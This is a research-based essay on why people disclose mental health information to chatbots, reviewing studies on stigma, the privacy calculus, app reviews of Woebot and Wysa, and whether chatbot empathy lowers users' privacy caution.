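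| Average number of symptoms reported, out of three | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard members (24) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Serving and former members (126) | not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Of these, people with milder symptoms on a separate checklist | not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Of these, people with more severe symptoms on that checklist | not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

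National Guard members reported statistically significantly more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. In the larger study, the overall difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), and all of it came from people with milder symptoms. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interview identifies people who play down their symptoms on questionnaires. However, part of the difference may result from how they divided the sample, because people selected for low scores on one questionnaire will tend to score low on a similar form, which makes the interview look more revealing.

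These results do not fit the view that freedom from judgment is all that matters. If it were, soldiers should have disclosed as much on the anonymous form as they did to the interviewer. Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to the interviewer's rapport with the soldiers. If they are right, people disclose most when they are talking to something that behaves like a person and know that no person is watching.

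Rapport is not the only possible explanation, though. The interviewer asked people to "tell me about" bad dreams, which invites a story, while the form only let them choose yes or no. Everyone also completed the anonymous form before the interview, so they had already been reminded of the symptoms. The researchers did not test a cold interviewer, so the results cannot show whether the interviewer's warmth made the difference.

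### Stigma as a reason for choosing a chatbot

Today's users give similar reasons. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support, mostly general-purpose chatbots. Of these, 53% said they had feared that talking to someone would lead to judgment or misunderstanding, and 62% had not wanted to burden or worry another person. Only 31% said professional help cost too much, and 29% that it wasn't available soon enough. Most had some access to care, as 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The survey listed more reasons about other people than about access, which may have skewed the results.

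Fear of being a burden is a different motive from fear of judgment, since a person may want to spare a friend who is kind and uncritical. A chatbot suits both motives because it can neither think badly of users nor worry about them. Students quoted in *Understanding University Students' Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps* made a related point about doctors. One said that with an app, you don't feel you are wasting a GP's time.

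Some people mainly want to avoid being seen getting help. Patients with social anxiety valued an AI assistant partly because nobody else could see them using it, according to *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*. *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* reports that users of STARS, a chatbot programme in Jordan, said it spared them from being seen getting psychiatric care. But STARS also gave users a human helper, and one user praised "talking to someone who truly understands me without judging", so a person can offer this too if the meeting is private enough.

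It is less clear how much stigma affects actual use. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) analysed written comments from 395 users of the purpose-built app Ash. Some of the researchers worked for the app's maker. Users who mentioned shame or stigma as a barrier to therapy rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those who did not, but they had somewhat fewer sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. Users who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions than those who did not, and users who mentioned difficulty getting an appointment had 64% more.

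The link between shame and helpfulness appeared only among users who had already seen a therapist, which is surprising if stigma keeps people out of therapy. This may be because the survey asked people who had never seen a professional why they hadn't, but invited the others to write anything about their experience with professionals. Comments from those who had seen one may therefore reflect disappointment with a particular therapist. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most respondents ranked constant availability and easy access above everything else, though students also valued anonymity.

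Using a chatbot can itself be embarrassing. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year judged themselves more harshly for turning to AI than other participants did. The researchers also raise the longer-term concern that someone who takes every painful subject to a chatbot has fewer chances to find out that a friend would have responded kindly. Experiments by Zhao and Epley found that people underestimate how willing others are to help them.

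Of the participants, 21% had turned to AI because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if the participant were admitted to hospital. The soldiers similarly feared what the army might do with their disclosures. A chatbot removes this danger only if the company that stores the conversation keeps it from anyone who could act on it.

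## The view that users weigh privacy risk against benefit

People who confide in a chatbot because it cannot judge them still have to decide whether to trust the company that stores what they type. According to the privacy calculus, they disclose something when the help they expect seems worth the risk that the information will reach the wrong people. On this view, a man who worries about privacy and still describes his drinking to a chatbot may have judged that the help is worth the risk, rather than acted carelessly. A company that wants users to be more open would have to offer more help or convince them that their data is safe.

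### From personal privacy to customer data

The idea dates back to at least 1977, when Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe described a "calculus of behavior" in which people consider what revealing something now might lead to later. According to *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), Laufer and Wolfe stressed that people cannot be sure they will keep control of the information and cannot foresee how society and technology will change.

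Business researchers later applied the idea to customers. In *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, Culnan and Armstrong (1999) started from the problem that firms depend on large amounts of customer data, but collecting it conflicts with customers' privacy. They found that better service could encourage customers to disclose information, and so could trust that the company would follow fair rules in handling it.

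In 2006 Tamara Dinev and Paul Hart published the version of the privacy calculus that most researchers now use, in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*. They asked 369 people how willing they were to give the personal information that online purchases require. Beliefs about privacy risk lowered willingness, while trust in the internet and personal interest in what it offered raised it and could outweigh the risk. This version is easier to test than the original because people can rate their beliefs on a scale, but it leaves out much of the uncertainty about the future that concerned Laufer and Wolfe.

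### The calculation and an example

Privacy concern alone is a poor measure of the weighing, as Beke, in *Consumers’ Privacy Calculus*, points out, because it ignores the benefits and how likely people think each consequence is. A simple formula can include both. A person discloses something if

p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … > q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …

Each b is the value the person places on a possible benefit, and p is how likely they think that benefit is. Each c is how bad they think a possible harm would be, and q is how likely they think that harm is. All four are the person's own estimates, so someone who misunderstands what a company does with data can do the sum correctly and still make a bad decision.

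Suppose an office worker called Lena is deciding whether to tell a plain, businesslike chatbot about her panic attacks.

| What might happen | Importance to Lena (points) | Likelihood, in her view | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot suggests an exercise that shortens the attacks | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| She feels relief at having told someone | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| **Expected benefit** | | | **26** |
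| She sees advertisements for anxiety products | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Her employer finds out | 240 | 10% | 24 |
| **Perceived risk** | | | **30** |

Lena keeps quiet because the benefit, 26, is less than the risk, 30. Most of the risk comes from an outcome she considers unlikely but very harmful. She could reduce the risk by leaving out her name and workplace, and still get the exercise. Users are therefore often choosing how much to disclose. Peng and colleagues found studies in which people protected themselves by withholding details or giving false ones.

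### Three ways humanlike design can change the result

If the chatbot has a name, remembers earlier conversations and replies warmly, there are three ways this could lead Lena to talk about her panic attacks.

A warm reply could raise the benefit she expects. If it makes her think relief is 70% likely, the expected benefit from relief rises from 6 to 14 and the total from 26 to 34, which is more than 30. Her new estimate may well be right, since people in the experiments by Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva felt more understood by a warm chatbot.

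It could also lower the risk she perceives. A considerate chatbot may make the company seem considerate, so she now puts the chance of her employer finding out at 5%. The perceived risk drops from 30 to 18, and she discloses. But the company's handling of data has not changed, and a friendly tone is not evidence about it. In Li and colleagues' experiment with triage chatbots, people who felt more social presence had less privacy concern. This fits the possibility, but the result was a correlation.

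Anthropomorphism could also make a user less likely to weigh privacy risk against benefit. When the chatbot asks about her last panic attack, she may tell it when the attack happened, as she would tell a friend. If she would still put the benefit of answering at 26 and the risk at 30, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

A researcher who only counts what Lena discloses will see the same increase in all three cases. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask about her expectations, or change the risk and see whether she responds.

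Humanlike design can also work against disclosure. Niu, Mazhar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding User Disclosure Intentions in Generative AI*, surveyed 1,034 users of general-purpose chatbots in China and found that those who perceived more empathy were more willing to disclose personal information, partly because they trusted the chatbot more. But the researchers point out that a very empathetic reply may make users wonder how much of their data the system is processing, or whether it could manipulate them.

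### How well the weighing predicts disclosure

Peng and colleagues reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus published between 2018 and 2023. Perceived costs had a statistically significant link with disclosure in 95 of them but not in the other 24. They attribute many of the 24 nonsignificant results to a mismatch between the costs and the disclosure that the studies measured. For example, researchers might ask people how much they worry about companies collecting their data, then use the answers to predict what those people tell their friends online. Sixteen of the 24 studies had such a mismatch, compared with about a quarter of the 95.

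This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Benefits predicted disclosure in 77 studies, but only 20 of those clearly matched the type of benefit to the type of disclosure. If mismatches were the main problem, they should have weakened the results for benefits as well. Counting significant results also does not measure how strong the links are.

Most of these studies estimate one path from benefits to disclosure and another from risks. Both paths could be significant even if nobody weighed benefits against risks, for example if some people thought only about the help and others only about the danger. Peng and colleagues cite Kezer and colleagues (2022), who recommend testing instead how the balance between a person's benefits and risks relates to what they disclose.

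Very little of this research concerns the kind of information people give a mental health chatbot. A hundred of the studies measured disclosure of personal data, such as contact details, and only 12 measured disclosure of feelings or vulnerabilities. Eleven dealt with AI services and five with online health services, while 33 dealt with social media. Most of the studies measured the intention to disclose instead of actual disclosure. Peng and colleagues also doubt that people can easily weigh emotional gains against losses of data, because the two have no common unit.

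### What app reviewers raised

Prakash and Das applied the privacy calculus, combined with UTAUT2, to mental health chatbots. They used public reviews because patients are hard to recruit and because people write reviews without a researcher asking questions. Their sample consisted of Google Play reviews of Woebot and Wysa, both scripted chatbots, from November 2016 to June 2019.

The study covered every review that gave either app three stars or fewer, 856 in all, and the 500 favourable reviews of each app that Google ranked as most relevant. Dropping 30 very short reviews left 1,826. Two researchers developed a list of codes, such as a complaint about permissions, and tested it by coding 400 reviews separately. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.86). One of them then coded the full set, and they grouped the 22 final codes into 12 subthemes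 and four themes.

| Theme | Subthemes | Typical remarks in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | usefulness, ease, price, enjoyment, social influence | helps me express difficult emotions; a friend or therapist recommended it; some exercises are behind a paywall |
| Perceived risk | privacy risk, safety risk | asks for too many permissions; made my anxiety worse |
| Trust | trust in the technology, trust in the provider | hesitant to rely on AI for emotional support; cannot trust the company with my data |
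| Perceived anthropomorphism | perceived empathy, intelligence, personality | like a supportive friend; misses the point; patronizing |

Reviewers valued help with anxiety and low mood, and some used the app alongside therapy. Others found it too simple for trauma or depression. The main complaint about ease of use was having to choose from prepared answers. One reviewer estimated that this happened 90% of the time and objected that therapy depends on listening. Some reviewers compared the price with a human therapist's, so an app could seem poor value even when it was cheap.

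Habit and supporting conditions, the other two factors in UTAUT2, did not appear in the reviews. Prakash and Das suggest that they may not matter for these apps, but reviewers may also just not mention them. Anyone who reviews an app already has a phone that runs it, and few people write a review to say that they use an app out of habit.

Reviewers also listed anonymity and the chatbot's inability to judge them as benefits. Privacy therefore counts as both a benefit and a risk, because talking to an app can hide a problem from family and doctors while revealing it to a company. Researchers call these social and institutional privacy, and answers to a general question about "privacy concern" can mix the two.

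### The privacy complaints

The privacy complaints were specific and mostly about the provider. One person uninstalled an app because its privacy policy was "too convoluted" for them to feel any confidence sharing very personal information. Another accused the company of passing users' data to Facebook and other firms for targeted advertising. Prakash and Das removed the apps' names from the quotations and did not check such accusations, so these reviews are evidence of what users believed. Woebot Health promised in its app's store listing that it had never sold or shared personal data with advertisers and never would.

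Some reviewers were also suspicious of the permissions apps requested. One asked why a mental health app needed access to photos and call logs, and another objected to repeated requests to connect to the fitness service Google Fit. The calculus explains that such requests put people off because they add risk without any obvious benefit. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus*, an experiment on online shopping, similarly found that offering people money for their information could make them less willing to give it when the information had little relevance to the purchase.

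Woebot was also available through Facebook Messenger, where Facebook's privacy policy applied to what people typed. One reviewer called this the app's biggest flaw. Someone might trust Woebot's maker but not Facebook, and a survey with only one question about trust would not show the difference. Prakash and Das advised companies to rely less on other firms' messaging services, explain their data practices in plain language, and avoid asking for unnecessary permissions or social media logins.

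Privacy can be decisive for some people, by their own account in these reviews. Two reviewers said they uninstalled the app because they did not trust it with their data. They had already installed it, so they had weighed the matter again after learning more. The sample does not include people who read the privacy policy first and never installed the app.

### Liked and disliked personalities

Reviewers attributed empathy, intelligence and a personality to these scripted apps. Some described a caring friend, and one wrote that the app "almost seems genuinely alive". Others found a similar manner rude, patronizing or infuriating, and one compared it to talking to someone who offers comfort without listening.

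Many complaints about intelligence arose because the apps searched for keywords, so a user who wrote that they were not suicidal could receive suicide prevention messages. Replies also became repetitive. Sympathetic wording loses its effect when the next message shows that the program has misunderstood. This suggests that a chatbot must be both warm and competent for a user to feel understood. General-purpose chatbots make such mistakes much less often, so the reviews probably understate how empathetic today's chatbots seem.

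One reviewer hated that the app felt like a real person, because it "feels like someone is judging me" and made their anxiety worse. A few others called an app creepy or weird. Prakash and Das interpret these reviews as evidence of the uncanny valley, but the reviews support that reading only weakly. The first reviewer feared judgment, the same fear that leads others to prefer a machine. "Creepy" could refer to the chatbot's manner or to the information it asked for. In the calculus, a humanlike personality was a benefit for some of these users and a drawback for others.

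### Safety as a separate cost

Prakash and Das separated safety risk from privacy risk. Privacy risk depends on what people or companies do with the user's information, while safety risk comes from the chatbot's effect on the user and would remain even if nobody else saw the conversation.

The reviews described three kinds of harm. Some people felt worse after using an app, including one who reported a panic attack. Others said their app handled self-harm badly. One wrote that it kept asking whether they wanted to hurt themselves, whatever they replied, until they felt pressured to do so. A few thought using a chatbot made lonely people lonelier. Reviews cannot establish that an app caused these harms, since people often turn to one when they are already getting worse.

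Suppose Lena thinks there is a 5% chance that talking about her attacks will set one off, and she rates the harm of an attack at 100 points. This adds 5 points to the risk side, for a total of 35, so she would not confide even in the warm chatbot, which has an expected benefit of 34. Researchers who asked her only about privacy would wrongly conclude that she was worried about her data.

Measures that make a chatbot safer can reduce privacy. Prakash and Das suggested that developers test how users react to letting an app contact a trusted friend in an emergency. Such contact could save a life, but it would also put off people like those in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues who had turned to AI because they feared the consequences of telling a professional.

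Prepared scripts and fixed answers also made the apps safer by keeping conversations within limits, but they made the apps repetitive. Language models remove those limits. The startup Yara AI launched a therapy chatbot in 2024 and closed it in 2025 because of the danger to people in crisis. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) reports that co-founder Joe Braidwood wrote that AI was dangerous, not just inadequate, for someone contemplating suicide. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) also reports the closure. Braidwood's statement is one founder's judgement and does not measure how often such harm occurs, but it is notable because it went against the company's commercial interest.

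Users may find safety harder to weigh than privacy, because they can read a privacy policy before typing anything but usually don't learn how a chatbot responds to a crisis until they are in one.

### What the reviews cannot establish

The sample is of little use for estimating how common any opinion was. Google Play listed about 22,800 reviews of the two apps, with average ratings of 4.6 for Woebot and 4.5 for Wysa. The critical reviews that Prakash and Das collected were fewer than 4% of that total but 45% of the final sample. They did this deliberately to give critics enough representation. It helped them find a wide range of complaints, but it makes the apps look much less popular than they were.

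The complaints are also mostly about one app, Wysa, which received 714 of the 826 critical reviews. Some of the critical reviews dated from 2016, whereas all the favourable ones came from the first half of 2019, so some complaints may concern problems that Wysa had already fixed.

Prakash and Das did not measure how much each factor mattered, and they propose their themes as material for later surveys. In the reviews, users typically praise the help or criticize the privacy policy, and rarely compare the two. The study identifies considerations that belong in a calculation of risk and benefit, but it does not establish whether users make that calculation.

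### Woebot and Wysa since 2019

Woebot remained scripted until it closed in 2025. In its *Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (2024), Woebot Health told users that writers had composed the app's conversations with help from clinical experts, and that users might need an access code from a partner organisation. The company also worked on a version that used generative AI. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reports a small exploratory randomised trial of that version. Alison Darcy, the company's founder, blamed the app's closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements.

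HLTH reported that Woebot users could download their conversations until the service closed, and that the company pledged to anonymize all account data after 31 July. A person who confided in Woebot in 2019 could hardly have weighed this when deciding what to share. This is an example of the uncertainty Laufer and Wolfe had in mind, since the record of a quick decision can outlast the service.

Wysa still operates and has moved closer to ordinary health care. In March 2025 it merged with April Health, which provides mental health care through primary care practices (HLTH, *April Health and Wysa Merge to Transform Behavioral Healthcare Access*, 2025). That September it bought Kins, a US physical therapy company (Pennic, *Wysa Acquires U.S. Physical Therapy Company Kins in “Reverse Acquisition”*, 2025). Chhabria and Schunck (2025) wrote for the World Economic Forum that Wysa had five million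 users in 65 countries, who could chat anonymously and received replies based on content by therapists. By 2026 Wysa reported that its AI was handling 1.5 million requests a quarter.

Wysa's 2019 reviewers were judging a self-help app. The company now also employs or works with people who treat patients. That could make help easier to reach, but it also gives careful users new reasons to ask who might see their conversations.

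## The view that apparent empathy weakens the weighing

The privacy calculus assumes that there is a moment when a person considers whether to disclose something. A friendly conversation may not contain one. A user who mentions a bad week gets a sympathetic reply and a question about what happened. Answering takes one sentence and leads to another question. After twenty minutes the company has an account of the user's marriage, medication and job, although the user never decided to provide one.

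Researchers who hold this view think that perceived empathy makes people less cautious. People focus on the conversation and give less thought to the risk, which lies outside it and in the future. This can happen even if they do not trust the company or believe that the program feels anything. Lena, the office worker in the earlier example, could tell a warm chatbot about her panic attacks while still thinking that the risk outweighed the benefit.

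### A shopping assistant with personal questions

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) reports an early experiment in which people conversed with a humanlike program in an online shop. In December 2000, the researchers invited 206 people, nearly all of them students in Berlin, to shop for a camera or a winter jacket. Luci, an animated 3-D assistant, offered them 56 multiple-choice questions, any of which they could decline to answer. Some questions helped them choose a product, but others had little to do with it, such as how photogenic or conceited they thought they were.

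Beforehand, participants filled in a privacy questionnaire and signed one of two statements. The milder one said that a reputable European company would receive the data and listed people's rights under EU law. The harsher one said that the data would go to an anonymous organisation and that nobody knew what it would do with them.

The researchers analysed 171 sessions. The 50 people with the strongest privacy concerns answered 86% of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points less than the least concerned. About a quarter of these 50 gave their home address, although Luci gave no reason for the request. People who had signed the harsher statement disclosed about as much as the others.

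Berendt, Günther and Spiekermann (2005), in *Privacy in E-Commerce*, suggested several reasons. The shop drew attention to what people could gain, whereas the questionnaire had drawn attention to what they could lose. Luci may also have put them in a good mood. And people generally assume that whoever they are talking to asks relevant questions, so they justify an odd one to themselves. This habit should be even stronger with a mental health chatbot, where almost any intimate question could be relevant.

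The experiment cannot establish how much Luci's manner contributed, because nobody answered the same questions on a plain form. Shoppers also had a chance of a 60% discount, and Berendt and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate its effect from the interface's. People who talked to Luci for longer stretches did answer slightly more questions (a correlation of 0.18), but answering more questions makes the stretches longer. Some shoppers seemed to be weighing privacy against benefit, since those who most disliked companies profiling them kept breaking off to check whether their answers had improved the recommendations.

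### The privacy paradox

In 2007 Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne coined the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes many examples, including a German experiment in which 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information. Nearly all of them then bought a DVD from a shop that charged one euro less than its rival but asked for their date of birth and monthly income.

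Some commentators conclude that people do not really value privacy. Others think that biases or manipulation keep people from acting on their real preferences. The claim about empathy fits the second view, since a chatbot's warmth would be one of the things that distort behaviour.

Solove thinks there is no privacy paradox. Surveys measure attitudes to privacy in general, while each purchase or conversation involves a decision about particular information in a particular setting. A person can want strict privacy laws and still tell a doctor, or a chatbot, about a panic attack. If Solove is right, KFF's finding that many people worried about the privacy of medical information and uploaded it anyway is not evidence that chatbots made them less cautious.

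Solove's objection has less force against the Berlin experiment. The researchers asked about particular kinds of information shortly before Luci did. They also varied the risk, and people's answers hardly changed.

### Resignation about data collection

Some people may disclose information because they have given up on protecting it. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) argued that marketers were wrong to describe Americans as willingly trading data for benefits. According to Penn Today's *Penn Study*, their telephone survey covered about 1,500 internet users. Of these, 58% wanted control over what marketers knew about them but had come to accept that they had little. Only about 4% agreed with all three bargains the survey described, such as a discount in return for a company collecting information without the customer's knowledge. People who knew more about marketers'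 methods were more likely to accept a discount for their data, so ignorance does not explain the result.

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, consider digital resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage people to feel helpless. *Privacy cynicism and its role in privacy decision making* (2024), a survey of 993 Americans, found that people who were more cynical about privacy took fewer steps to protect it.

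Resignation differs from a lowered guard because it is an attitude towards companies rather than a response to the conversation, so a resigned user should be as open with a curt chatbot as with a warm one. Resignation is also a better explanation for sharing shopping data than for sharing secrets. A supermarket already knows what its customers buy, but someone who has never told anyone about their panic attacks has less reason to think that a company knows about them.

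Defenders of the privacy calculus can account for resignation, too. If Lena thinks her employer is equally likely to find out whether or not she confides in the chatbot, confiding adds nothing to that risk, so the benefit is reason enough to confide. Turow and colleagues object to calling such a choice a fair trade, because a person who sees no way of keeping the information private has not agreed that the benefit is worth the loss.

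### The control paradox

In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) looked for cases where feeling safe led people to take more risk. They compared privacy settings to seat belts, which protect drivers but may also encourage them to drive less carefully.

In the first of three experiments, students answered up to 40 questions for profiles on a planned campus website. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish every profile and 65 that it would publish a random half. The second group faced less risk but answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues think the random selection made students feel less in control. Students might also have been less interested in writing a profile that was half as likely to be seen, but the second group wrote as much as the first in reply to open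 questions.

The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could see the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if staff as well as students would have access. When publication was certain, the audience made less difference. The paper gives inconsistent statistics for that remaining difference (t = 0.864 but p = 0.052), so its size is unclear. The researchers concluded that feeling in control of publication had distracted students from who would read their answers.

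In the third experiment, 134 students answered ten yes-or-no questions about matters such as stealing and taking drugs. For some, answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box next to each answer they were willing to publish, and the share they let the researchers publish was about 36 percentage points larger. Another group had one box for all their answers and further boxes for their gender, age and country of birth. Every student in this group ticked all the boxes, although those details make a person much easier to identify.

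Brandimarte and colleagues tested whether people were weighing the risk well by checking whether disclosure changed with things that should not matter, such as a tick box, and stayed the same when something important changed, such as the chance of being identified. They used this test because nobody can say how much a student ought to have disclosed.

A chatbot's warmth is harder to judge by this test than a tick box is. Warmth does not change what the company does with a conversation, but feeling understood may be part of what the user came for. Someone who tells a warm chatbot more than a plain one may therefore be weighing the risk sensibly. A stronger sign that warmth weakens the weighing would be a user who tells the warm chatbot just as much when the risk is greater.

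### Interviews with 21 chatbot users

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American adults between June and August 2025 and asked them directly how empathy affected what they shared. The participants came from the research recruitment site Prolific, and all had turned to chatbots for therapy or companionship as well as other purposes. All had used ChatGPT and 15 had used Google's Gemini, so the findings mainly concern general-purpose chatbots. The recruitment materials did not mention privacy, and the interviewers raised it only after asking what empathy meant to participants and when they had noticed it in a chatbot.

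Cao and colleagues identified five components in participants' descriptions of empathy.

| Component | What participants meant by it | Did they see it in chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | grasping someone's thoughts, situation or feelings accurately | yes |
| Resonating | feeling emotions that match the other person's | mostly no |
| Caring | being genuinely concerned about the other person | mostly no |
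| Expressing | conveying support and acceptance through words and tone | yes |
| Helping | giving useful advice, or disagreeing when appropriate | yes |

Of the 21 participants, 16 to 20 regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and 12 to 15 thought that resonating with someone and caring about them required feelings that a program could not have. The paper reports these ranges instead of exact numbers.

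Almost all participants nevertheless said they shared more when they perceived empathy. They linked this to understanding and expressing, the parts of empathy they did see in chatbots. One participant had talked a lot to a chatbot about losing their father, and valued that it recalled earlier conversations and treated the grief as reasonable. Another felt understood when a chatbot named reasons for their feelings that they had not mentioned, and said this would make them more willing to describe past events.

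Some participants raised privacy before the interviewers did. One worried about who might read or analyse their messages, and contrasted chatbots with health professionals, who have a legal duty to keep information safe. Yet most participants took no steps to protect themselves when talking to chatbots. Cao and colleagues write "most" in their results but "almost all" in their discussion, so the number could be from 12 to 20.

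A few participants took empathy as a sign of better data protection. One who used Flourish saw the chatbot as designed to be empathetic and assumed that its makers would give users' security high priority. This participant expected less privacy from ChatGPT and was less willing to tell it deeply personal details. The participant did weigh the risks, but relied on a guess about the company, much as other users rely on mistaken beliefs about legal protection. Cao and colleagues suggest that perceived empathy may create a false sense of security, as privacy settings do, but they offer this only as a possibility because participants did not explain why they took no precautions.

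### Disclosure to a program that feels nothing

Cao and colleagues conclude that empathy can put users' privacy at risk even if it doesn't make a chatbot seem human. Participants knew the difference between a chatbot's empathy and a person's, and still gave it sensitive information. Many did so to get something useful, since a chatbot can give more relevant advice when it knows more about their situation. The researchers therefore doubt that reminding users that a chatbot's empathy is not human would be enough to protect them.

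The interviews support this conclusion if "seeming human" means that users believe the program has feelings. They do not rule out mindless anthropomorphism, which requires no such belief. One participant was sure that chatbots could only mimic empathy, yet also said that an empathetic chatbot "seems more human and less robotic". The participant added that with such a chatbot "you let down your guard" and may share identifying information without realising it. Nass's theory predicts that people can respond this way without believing that the program has feelings.

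This participant's remark is the clearest support in the interviews for the idea that warmth weakens the weighing of risks against benefits, but it is a general statement about what "you" do, not an account of a particular conversation. Most of the other accounts are compatible with the privacy calculus, since people who share more because they feel understood or expect better advice may simply have come to expect a larger benefit.

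Some participants found it easier to open up because the chatbot lacked feelings. One said they could tell ChatGPT more than they could tell a person because it had no "genuine empathy", so they would not feel embarrassed. This fits the view that people confide in machines because machines do not judge. But another said they would be less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake or robotic.

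### When empathy makes people share less

Warm language also made some users suspicious. One participant complained that a chatbot seemed manipulative because it responded to their frustration instead of dealing with the mistake that caused it. Another felt that a chatbot had tried to manipulate them a little with sympathy after it failed at a task, and said this made them less open.

These cases limit the claim that apparent empathy makes people less cautious. Expressing sympathy may have that effect when a chatbot also understands or helps, but can make people more cautious when the chatbot does neither. The reviewers of Woebot and Wysa complained similarly about comforting words from a program that misunderstood them. In the interviews, though, the sympathy followed failed tasks. Someone who is grieving may not want a solution, and so may not notice that the chatbot offers none.

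The study's sample also limits the weight of its main finding. Only people who had perceived empathy in a chatbot could take part, so the study left out anyone who had found chatbots cold or had stopped using them for that reason. With 21 participants, it cannot estimate how common any reaction is among users in general.

Interviews also cannot establish that empathy caused the extra disclosure. Disclosure could instead increase perceived empathy, as in the experiment by Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, where people who disclosed more then felt better understood. The interviewers asked participants how their disclosure would differ between chatbots with and without empathy, which invites them to describe a difference. And if people let their guard down without noticing, they cannot report it.

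### Relief now and harm later

Defenders of the privacy calculus reply that a user who gives a privacy risk little weight has still weighed it. Talking to a chatbot at night can bring relief within minutes, whereas a leak might happen in five years or never, and the user cannot know what its consequences would be. From the outside, a decision that gives such a vague harm little weight looks the same as one made without thinking about the risk at all.

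Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested two reasons why people might discount future harm to their privacy. The first is temptation, where people give too much weight to immediate benefits and may regret it later. The second is uncertainty about what will happen to their information and how much it could hurt them.

Temptation and uncertainty about the risks both lead people to disclose information. People who expect to be tempted should want to restrict their choices in advance, as someone on a diet might avoid buying biscuits, while people who are uncertain should want to keep their options open until they know more. In Cofone's online field experiment, participants chose to keep their options open rather than commit in advance. Cofone concluded that people disclose because they do not know enough about the risks, not because they give in to temptation.

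This result supports only part of the reply. It makes disclosure look reasonable, but Cofone rejects the idea that people disclose just enough to balance benefit against risk, because they lack the information to do so. The experiment also used a survey and a voucher, and people may be more tempted to disclose when talking with a chatbot that seems to care.

Some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed restricted themselves in advance. A few used only text because they thought it was easier to get absorbed in a spoken conversation and reveal something by accident. One said that impulsivity was the main problem and that people might give away their medical history when "caught up in the conversation". These users expected to be less careful during a conversation than before it, which fits temptation or a lowered guard better than uncertainty.

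### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Both sides predict that people will disclose more to a warm chatbot, so finding that they do cannot settle the question. The two sides disagree about what happens when the risk changes. Researchers could randomly assign people to a warm or a plain chatbot, then tell half of each group that the company deletes their conversations and the other half that it sells them. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of people who answer an intimate question.

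| Chatbot | Company deletes the conversation | Company sells the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% |
| Warm, if users still weigh the risk | 80% | 50% |
| Warm, if warmth weakens the weighing | 80% | 75% |

If warmth only adds to the expected benefit, more people should talk to the warm chatbot, but the threat of a sale should still put many of them off. If warmth weakens the weighing, the threat should make much less difference to people using the warm chatbot than to people using the plain one.

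Earlier experiments came close to this design. Spiekermann and colleagues varied the risk and saw little change in disclosure, but they did not compare Luci with a plain version. Brandimarte and colleagues varied both students' feeling of control and who would read their answers, and found that feeling in control made students less sensitive to who the readers would be. Repeating that experiment with warmth in place of control would test the claim about empathy.

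The change in risk would have to be large. Suppose a warm chatbot raises the benefit Lena expects to 34 points. If the risk rose from 30 to 33, she would still talk, even if she were weighing it carefully. The researchers could tell whether she was still weighing the risk only if it rose above 34. They would also have to ask participants whether they believed the warning. Someone who assumes that a kind chatbot has a responsible company behind it might dismiss the warning, and would then still be weighing the risk but underestimating it.

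## Do people disclose more, or worry less, when a chatbot seems human?

People should disclose more to a chatbot that seems human if they trust it more or if its apparent empathy makes them less cautious. But they should disclose less if they confide in machines because machines do not judge them. The privacy calculus is consistent with either result. Some experiments have found more disclosure, some less, and some no difference. Klein's meta-analysis cannot resolve the question because its average combines several different outcomes.

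Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers made a chatbot seem human. Some told participants they were talking to a person. Others gave the chatbot a memory, a face or a life story and let participants know it was a program.

### Believing that the partner is a person

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment in which some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. The partner was always a person, because the researchers thought chatbots could not yet respond well to someone's feelings. Participants talked either about a problem and how they felt about it, or about their schedule for the day. Ho describes the experiment in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*.

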